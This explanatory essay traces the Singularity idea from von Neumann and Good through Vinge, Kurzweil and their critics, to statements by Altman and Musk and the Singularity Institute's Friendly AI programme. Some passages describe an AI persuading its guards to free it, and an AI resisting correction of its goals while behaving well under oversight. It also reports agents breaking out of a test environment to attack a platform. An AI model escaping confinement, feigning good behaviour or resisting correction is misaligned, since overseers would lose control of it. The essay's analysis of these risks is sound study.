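# The technological Singularity: how it guides existential-risk organisations and what researchers make of it

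## What people mean by the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change becomes self-reinforcing and too fast for humans to control or predict. Most versions of the idea centre on artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could take over the work of designing better machines, the speed of human researchers would no longer limit progress. Some people who expect a Singularity look forward to it, while others fear that humanity may not survive it, and a number of organisations exist to improve humanity's chances. Scientists have variously supported, doubted and openly ridiculed the idea, partly because people often use the word to mean different things.

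Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, in the sense that matters here, for a point in time at which a quantity in a model grows without limit. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* gives a simple example in which computers design faster computers, and each doubling of speed takes the designers 18 months of their own thinking time. Because the designers also get faster, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second nine, and the third four and a half. The endless series adds up to 36 months, at which point the speed in the model is infinite. A quantity that doubles every 18 calendar months, by contrast, stays finite on every date. The technological Singularity requires only change too fast or too strange for people to keep up with, not infinite growth.

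### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had helped to found an existential-risk organisation, wrote a short essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007). It distinguishes three theses that people call the Singularity: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each, it gives a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating change view holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technology helps to make more technology, so the pace rises and the recent past is a poor guide. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and a forecaster can predict roughly when particular inventions will arrive. None of this requires a superhuman mind. Change could be fast and rather predictable while human scientists still did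 all the thinking, with chips continuing to double in power for fifty years and medicine and transport improving with them.

The event horizon view is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology produces better minds, the future will be different in kind. The strong version adds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being equally smart. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves could only be predicted by someone who played at its level. This claim, too, can be true without the others. If geneticists raised a few hundred people who could outthink everyone else but had no idea how to produce anyone smarter still, there would be no runaway increase in intelligence and perhaps no acceleration in progress, but ordinary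 people would still be unable to predict what the newcomers would do. The strong version does seem to overreach, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still be fairly confident that it will beat him.

The intelligence explosion thesis holds that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process produces minds far above the human level. This would not require a prior trend of progress. AI research could stagnate for a century before one laboratory found a program that could redesign itself and go through thousands of versions in a month. It also would not require an event horizon, beyond which the future can't be predicted, because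 programmers who had managed to keep the program's goal fixed might know quite well what it would do with its new abilities.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims of these definitions support one another and only the strong claims conflict, although later summaries, including the archived Wikipedia article, tend to report that he found the definitions incompatible. He gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The strong event horizon claim would make any forecast for 2099 worthless, while the strong intelligence explosion claim would make this one wrong because progress would speed up once machines drove it. The definitions also need different evidence. Falling computing prices support accelerating change, but they give no reason by themselves to think that a self-improving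 program would cause an intelligence explosion.

### From von Neumann to Good

Histories of the idea usually begin with *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial essay in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer, about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not make clear which of them used the word "singularity", though later authors have generally credited von Neumann. In mathematics, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value near an essential singularity, so the phrase, read strictly, suggests a failure of prediction more than growth without limit. Ulam did not explain whether he meant it that strictly.

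In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann raised the more practical worry that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached a limit on safety, though progress itself could continue. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry had always had more territory and larger political units to expand into, but then that room began to run out. This part of his argument doesn't involve thinking machines, but it already links acceleration to survival.

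The machines come from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the reasoning into a few lines, and nearly every later version descends from them. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
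2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

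People who quote the passage often leave out the proviso, as the archived Wikipedia article does, which makes Good seem purely optimistic. The proviso is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than before switching it on. The machine would therefore have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. In an earlier report, from 1959, Good wrote that such an explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Stafforini reproduces the passage from that report in an online collection of quotations.

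I. J. Good nevertheless wanted the machine built soon. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

The gap in the argument lies between the third step and the fourth, because "even better" doesn't specify how much better. If one generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, every machine designs a better one, but the series levels off little more than a fifth above its starting point. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly. Yudkowsky's chain reaction assumes this condition, which Good's wording leaves out. Philosophers, most notably David Chalmers, have since reconstructed the argument more carefully.

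Several current terms come from this passage. Good's ultraintelligent machine is now called a *superintelligence*, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's hypothesis that this process leads to a rapid rise in machine intelligence. A company whose AI writes part of the code for its next AI already has a modest form of recursive self-improvement, whether or not an explosion follows.

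*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides the hypothesis further by what the machines have to improve. In a *software intelligence explosion*, better algorithms, data and training are enough, even if the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. The second kind also needs AI to design better chips, and the third needs it to run the factories that produce them as well. The software version gets most of the attention because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip plant.

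### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the Singularity and capitalised the word. He first used the term in a one-page opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge lists the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in it that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His concern was partly professional, and he joked that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

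Vinge set out the idea more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four possible routes: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers close enough to make the users superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human minds would be much easier than building artificial ones from scratch.

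Vinge explained the expected speed by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to a problem about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such trials at much higher speed would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from other animals. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and he read von Neumann as having had in mind only ordinary progress, which Vinge thought would bring riches but no Singularity.

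Vinge acknowledged that he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Designers would then be unable to automate their increasingly complex work, improvements in hardware performance would begin to slow in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever "wake up".

Vinge's essay contains all three of Yudkowsky's theses: accelerating progress in hardware, a runaway growth in intelligence, and a future that can't be predicted. When *Wired* asked him in 1995 why he called the event a singularity, he gave only the third as his reason, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (the interview is in Elon University's archive of predictions).

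The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he fitted exponential curves to the history of technology and arrived at a date of about 2045. Yudkowsky classifies him under accelerating change, which fits Kurzweil's method, but his definition is closer to Vinge's. In the passages that Wikipedia quotes, Kurzweil uses the word only for the time when machine intelligence far exceeds that of all human brains combined, not for the earlier advances in computing.

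### Why survival became a purpose

Vinge subtitled his 1993 paper *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* and asked in it whether events could "be guided so that we may survive". I. J. Good had thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but Vinge thought it depended on what happened afterwards. He listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes, though he did not treat it as the worst.

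The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for such outcomes in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classes a worldwide recession as global but endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. An *existential risk* is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom therefore counts as an existential disaster a future in which humans survive but can never develop into something more capable. Anyone who accepts this definition has a reason to want humanity to pass safely through the Singularity rather than give up advanced technology for good.

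Bostrom's paper treats superintelligence as one hazard among many. The makers of a superintelligence might give it a badly chosen goal. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In his rough, tentative ranking of the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal comes fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

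Preparation looked urgent because people expected the change to be fast and hard to foresee, with only one chance to get it right. Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that the human era could be over within a month or two, or a day or two. The change would be hard to foresee for the reasons behind the event horizon comparison. Societies have learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by suffering them and doing better the next time, but Bostrom argues that an existential disaster leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors", so any protection must be in place beforehand.

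Vinge argued that prohibition would fail because every advance in automation is so valuable economically and militarily that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubted that confinement would work, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe, he thought, would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. But people could still influence how the Singularity begins, much as a small push decides where an avalanche starts. Bostrom added an economic reason why nobody was likely to do this work by default. Lower existential risk benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing for it, so markets will tend to supply too little.

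That leaves room for organisations with a special mission, and some adopted one in nearly these terms. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute, a research organisation, "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". They use "the Singularity" as another name for that explosion, which commits the institute to only one of the three theses.

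Existential-risk organisations could hardly have adopted the strong form of the event horizon idea, which holds that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. If that were true, nobody could tell which preparations would help and which would do harm. Vinge saw the difficulty when he conceded that, as with avalanches, "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". Planning for survival makes sense only if the outcome depends on something that people can understand and influence in advance, such as a machine's initial goals. The case for such planning also relies heavily on machine intelligence rising quickly. If the rise took decades and failures were small enough to recover from, much of the ordinary trial and error that Bostrom ruled out would become possible again.

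## The view that the Singularity is coming and is welcome

Ray Kurzweil is looking forward to the Singularity. He made his name by inventing machines that read printed text. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for their inventions, not because the inventions don't work, so he took up forecasting and built mathematical models of how quickly different technologies improve.

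### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats biological evolution and technology as one continuous process. Each stage supplies better tools for building the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, and the rate of growth also rises. The first cells took billions of years to evolve and Homo sapiens only hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web went from nothing to worldwide use in about a decade.

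Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles roughly every ten years. At that pace, the 21st century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He puts the figure at 20,000, apparently because he expects the doubling itself to speed up. He thinks forecasters miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and they extend the line.

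His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines had used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil therefore expected three-dimensional chips to continue the growth after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

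He fitted this formula to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. To get dates from the curve, he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The curve reaches that level in about 2023 and the combined power of ten billion human brains in about 2049. If the estimate is ten times too low, the dates are only a few years later, because the curve is so steep.

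This growth is doubly exponential, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It is extremely fast but finite on every date, so Kurzweil's Singularity isn't a mathematical singularity. Readers often miss this. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, explains his Singularity as the point where the rate of progress approaches infinity. Ord points out in a footnote to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Kurzweil thought infinite growth in a finite time unlikely and preferred the doubly exponential curve. Kurzweil's reason was that he couldn't see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

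### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil accepts that fast hardware alone isn't enough to make a machine think. In 2001 he believed that the most promising way to get the software was to scan the human brain in fine detail and copy its design. The scanning would eventually be done by robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries. He argued that a machine that reached the human level would immediately surpass it, because machines can copy skills to one another and people can't. A program that has learned French, for example, can be copied to a million computers the same day.

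Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He chose 2045 for the Singularity because he calculated that the computing power added worldwide that year, for about a trillion dollars, would be a billion times that of all human brains combined. The billionfold threshold was his choice. His projected growth curve doesn't change at that point, and by his figures machines would overtake the combined capacity of human brains as early as the 2030s.

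The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept both dates. Its biggest change was the route to human-level AI. Kurzweil now expected this to come mainly from large neural networks trained on text, the technology behind ChatGPT, which had made far more progress than brain scanning. He still expected people to merge with AI, through tiny devices that would link the brain to cloud computers during the 2030s.

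### Merger as the answer to danger

Kurzweil takes the dangers seriously, at least in principle. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up some lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Kurzweil disagreed only with this remedy, and defended Joy against critics who thought the dangerous machines were a century away. He also wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people's ability to pull the plug is an illusion.

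Kurzweil is reassured because he expects people to merge with the new intelligence. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts that intelligent nano-robots will become part of people's bodies and brains, so that people grow more intelligent along with their machines. He expects their civilisation to remain human, even if most of its thinking no longer happens in neurons. He predicts that people who prefer to stay as they are will see superhuman intelligences as "transcendent servants", who can satisfy every human wish with a trivial part of their capacity.

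The 2005 book recommends countering particular hazards with defensive technology, such as monitoring for dangerous pathogens, and with limited moratoriums. Its advice on AI is more general. People should strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in human society, because the machines will develop within it and reflect its values. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Kurzweil responded with the essay *Don't delay AI development for large language models*. He argued that those who paused would fall behind those who didn't, and that a pause would set back medicine and energy research too much.

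This answer depends heavily on the order of events. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the link between brains and computers some years later. In between, machines at or above the human level would exist separately from people, and a later merger wouldn't protect people from them. The argument would then rest entirely on the claim that machines will absorb good values from their surroundings, and Kurzweil offers little evidence for it.

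### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil argues that acceleration began long before computers. He charts milestones such as the first cells, the first stone tools and the invention of printing, and the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. Critics objected that anyone can produce such a pattern by choosing suitable events. Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book with a chart that combined fifteen lists by different people and institutions, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and showed the same trend.

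The physicist Theodore Modis had collected most of those lists himself, and he disagreed with Kurzweil's interpretation of them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he assumed that all milestones were equally important and used the gaps between them to measure how fast complexity was growing. An exponential curve fitted the data, but so did a logistic one, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then flattens. On the logistic fit, the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis accused Kurzweil of lacking scientific rigour.

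The fifteen lists answer the charge that Kurzweil hand-picked his events, but they don't rule out a bias that all the compilers share. Anyone writing around 2000 would probably have thought of the Internet as a milestone, while an equally large change 40,000 years ago may have left no trace. Modis's conclusion has the same weakness, because he used the same data.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay had already answered the claim that all growth flattens. It accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, so the overall trend continues. This happened repeatedly in computing, but it is much less clear that it happens everywhere. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that broke his law. Crewed spaceflight is an obvious one, since nobody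 has followed the Moon landings with the bases and planetary expeditions that an exponential trend would have led to.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different argument against the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

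Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their conclusion that Kurzweil's date would require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding every part of the brain. They accepted that a Singularity might happen one day, but thought it was a very long way off.

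In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. He argued that the brain's complexity is limited because the genome that specifies its design holds only about 50 million bytes when compressed. A few basic patterns must therefore recur throughout the brain, he reasoned, and researchers can learn them without tracing every connection. He also denied that software was standing still, citing a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

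Neither side foresaw that language models would come from the third route, building from scratch. Their designers needed no detailed theory of the brain, so although the complexity brake may well describe neuroscience, AI did not have to wait for neuroscience. Kurzweil was right that software could improve quickly, but the improvement did not depend on his argument from the genome. Allen and Greaves's worry that each new discovery takes more effort than the last also applies to AI research, and is part of the debate over runaway self-improvement.

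### How his forecasts have done

Kurzweil cites his record of predictions as a reason to trust his method. By his count, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained 147 predictions for 2009. He graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), marking 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the predictions.

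Others have rated the predictions lower. The journalist Alex Knapp reviewed about a dozen of them for *Forbes* in 2012 and judged most inaccurate. Kurzweil replied that Knapp had taken a small selection and misread the wording. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009, and they rated fewer than half as true or even weakly true. In 2020 he had about thirty volunteers grade about a hundred predictions for 2019, and more than half of their verdicts were a plain "false".

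Kurzweil's score of 86 per cent and Armstrong's of less than half differ partly because the predictions' wording can be read in more than one way. A prediction that people will commonly use some device can be marked right because the device is on sale, or wrong because few people own one. Armstrong's numbers deserve more weight because his graders had no stake in the result, but they don't show whether Kurzweil was mistaken or just early.

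The 2001 forecast for hardware is easier to check. A leading graphics card of 2022 cost $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations a second. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was several hundred times higher per $1,000, or more than ten times higher if one counts the card's least precise arithmetic. Yet his prediction that computers would read and make sense of documents by the second decade of the century was only a little early. That is a good result for Kurzweil as a forecaster of AI, but it weakens his method, because he derived his dates from a fall in the price of computing that did not happen on schedule.

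### Singularity University

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California in 2008 to spread this outlook. Despite its name, it awards no ordinary degrees. It began with a ten-week summer programme, held on a NASA research campus, in which teams planned ventures that might improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. It also sold short courses to executives. It taught students to expect exponential progress in fields such as AI and biotechnology and to use it against poverty, disease and other large problems.

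In December 2012, Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute had helped to found. The institute sold its name in the same deal, which left Singularity University as the best-known organisation with "Singularity" in its title. The university mostly sees opportunities in rapid change, and it prepares people to profit from that change and spread the benefits. It has no research programme for controlling a superintelligence, and would hardly need one if humans merge with machines as Kurzweil expects.

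### Altman and Musk

The heads of AI companies have since taken up the word. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity". Four months later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

The rest of the post is calmer than its opening. Altman describes several feedback loops that are already under way. AI tools help researchers build better AI, profits from AI pay for more data centres, and robots may soon build other robots. He calls the first of these "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says it isn't the same as a system that rewrites its own code without help. He predicted systems that could produce new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, but he gave no date for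 superintelligence.

Commentators have read more into the post than Altman claimed. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, read it in much the same way, but objected that AI has shown no self-sustaining improvement. He points out that existing systems improve particular programs towards goals that people have set. This is a good argument against the idea that an intelligence explosion is already under way, but Altman had not claimed that one was. His forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman accepts that many of the results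 are correct but denies that they show AI can invent new concepts.

Altman's Singularity is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Exponential progress, he writes, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", so people will get used to each new wonder and ask for the next. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's version. But Kurzweil also believes that the curve is smooth and only looks like a break to people with ordinary minds. Their predictions differ more in what would prove them wrong, because Kurzweil names years and quantities, whereas almost any new AI ability could count as confirmation of Altman's.

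In July 2026 Altman and Musk both said that the Singularity had arrived. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman told a podcast. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove that the Singularity had arrived, because the agents were still pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. If a Singularity means change that outruns human control or prediction, Jackson's test is reasonable, and neither Altman nor Musk offered a test of his own.

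Altman's welcome is also conditional. His "best path forward" begins with solving the alignment problem, which he describes as a robust guarantee that AI systems will learn and act on what people collectively want in the long run, and only then moves on to making superintelligence cheap and widely available. His post doesn't explain how anyone would obtain that guarantee, or what should happen if the takeoff happens before anyone has it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when Mowshowitz believes that by default it won't be.

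## The Singularity Institute and the case for making superintelligence safe

The Singularity Institute did more than any other organisation to get the Singularity treated as a safety problem, but its original aim was to reach the Singularity quickly. On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20 years old, announced in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) a scheme to bring about the Singularity through open-source AI. "Assuming we get started soon," he wrote, "the target date is 2010." The scheme, *The Plan to Singularity*, relied on a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". Within a few years Yudkowsky no longer trusted a machine to make that decision unless someone had first designed its goals.

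In July 2000 he and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose they gave on their tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". They meant to build this AI themselves, and in 2001 the Institute began work on a programming language for AI, called Flare, which it cancelled two years later.

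Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky changed his mind and came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He also tried to show that locking such a machine up wouldn't help. In two games in 2002, he played an AI confined to a computer and persuaded each human gatekeeper to release it. He persuaded a third in 2005. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge how he did it or whether a machine could do the same.

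By 2005 the Institute was giving talks on existential risk, and Yudkowsky was writing about AI for an academic volume on global catastrophes. But the Institute still wanted to build AI, and its 2007 mission was to develop a safe, self-modifying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason across all the subjects people can. In 2008 it backed OpenCog, an open-source project with that aim. Its mission statement did not mention the chance of "humanity surviving future technological advances" until 2010.

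### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky and colleagues set out the Institute's mature case in their 2010 paper. They start from I. J. Good's claim that machines able to improve machines could set off an intelligence explosion. They accept that although every improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, progress also gets harder because the easiest improvements come first. They give two reasons to expect the first effect to be stronger. If software is the bottleneck, there may already be a glut of hardware by the time someone writes the right program, so many copies could run at high speed. Humans are also unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence, since they are "the first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization". These are reasons to take an explosion seriously, but they don't establish its speed, which Yudkowsky and colleagues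 admit is hard to estimate.

The second step is that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human goals. Working out how to reach a goal is a separate skill from choosing one, so a very capable mind could in principle pursue almost any goal, including a trivial one. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. If that is right, nobody can assume that a machine will become kind as it becomes more intelligent. Some sceptics agree, including the economist Bryan Caplan. When Yudkowsky asked him which premises he rejected, Caplan (2016) accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of that premise too full of jargon to judge.

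The third step is that machines with very different goals would have some aims in common. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and human survival depends on the same resources. A machine built to make paperclips would not have to hate anyone to use up what people need to live. With most goals, a machine would also have a reason to keep its goal from being changed. The 2010 paper illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. The paper presents this as a hopeful point, since a benevolent AI would want to stay benevolent through every rewrite of its own code. But by the same reasoning, a machine with a bad goal would resist its programmers' attempts to correct it.

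Such a machine might also behave well as long as people could switch it off. Its makers could then learn little from good test results about what it would do once it was powerful, and by that time they might no longer be able to repair it. The last step in the argument is therefore that there may be no second attempt. Bostrom had made the same point about existential disasters in general, and Yudkowsky put it at the centre of a widely read 2022 essay on AI, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*.

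The last step depends heavily on the first, because a gradual rise in machine intelligence would allow trial and error. The argument also assumes that an advanced AI will pursue a goal of its own, and this assumption became the subject of the Institute's best-known dispute.

### Friendly AI

The Institute's answer was Friendly AI, its term for AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the AI improves itself. This is more ambitious than a set of safety rules. A cleverer machine may get around a rule that blocks what it wants to do, so the designer has to choose, from the enormous range of possible minds, one that wants to be Friendly.

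According to the 2010 paper, this is possible because a program's aims are easier to check than its results. An engineer who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue can't prove that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but can see that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Similarly, engineers might be able to prove what a self-improving AI is trying to do, even though they can't guarantee that it will succeed. They would need something close to proof. If a tactic fails, the AI can try another, but it might have to make a million changes to its own code in a row without a single catastrophic mistake.

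Specifying what the machine should want is harder. Human values are too complicated to list, and people have revised them over time. An AI that kept the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper therefore suggests a machine that learns values from people and then does what they would ask for if they knew more, thought faster and could reflect on themselves. Yudkowsky had described a version of this in 2004 under the name *coherent extrapolated volition*. It describes a good outcome more than a method for reaching one. Nobody knew how to compute what humanity would want under those conditions, or whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree.

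The Institute thought this work had to be done before anyone knew how to build a powerful AI. The 2010 paper argued that a global treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because of the technology's benefits and the competitive advantage it offers. If someone was going to build a superintelligence anyway, the theory of how to make it Friendly had to be ready by then. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, gave a further reason to put AI ahead of other dangers. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he argued that success against engineered diseases or nanotechnology would only protect humanity until the next dangerous invention, whereas a Friendly superintelligence could prevent all the other catastrophes.

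### The Summits and the search for recruits

But the Institute did little of this research for most of its first twelve years. Muehlhauser explained that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the Institute had to build a movement to get both.

The most visible part of that movement was the Singularity Summit, which the Institute launched with Ray Kurzweil at Stanford University in May 2006 and ran every year until 2012. By 2011, when the Institute published its *Strategic Plan*, the Summit drew about 1,000 people and was starting to make a profit. The plan credits it with bringing in speakers who went on to do relevant work, among them the philosopher David Chalmers. But most speakers talked about whatever technology interested them. *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a short history by a supporter,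 says the event had always been off-topic for the Institute. Critics have since accused the Summit of helping to start AI companies.

Yudkowsky recruited people by spending years writing about how to reason well, first on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* and from 2009 on LessWrong, a site he set up for the purpose. He also wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction on the same theme. He thought people needed better habits of reasoning before they could think sensibly about superintelligence. His writing brought in both people and money. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of the organisation's major donors in 2013 had first come across it through the Harry Potter story.

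### Could one project race ahead?

The plan for Friendly AI mattered most if the first self-improving machine could outpace all its rivals, since its goals would then determine everyone's future. Hanson doubted that it could. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which the organisation later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

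Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help to improve one another, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He then pointed out that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

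Hanson reasoned that making a useful tool takes a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a single project that cut itself off from that community would fall behind. He also thought that leads had become harder to keep. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He argued that this was mainly because knowledge leaked from one group to another.

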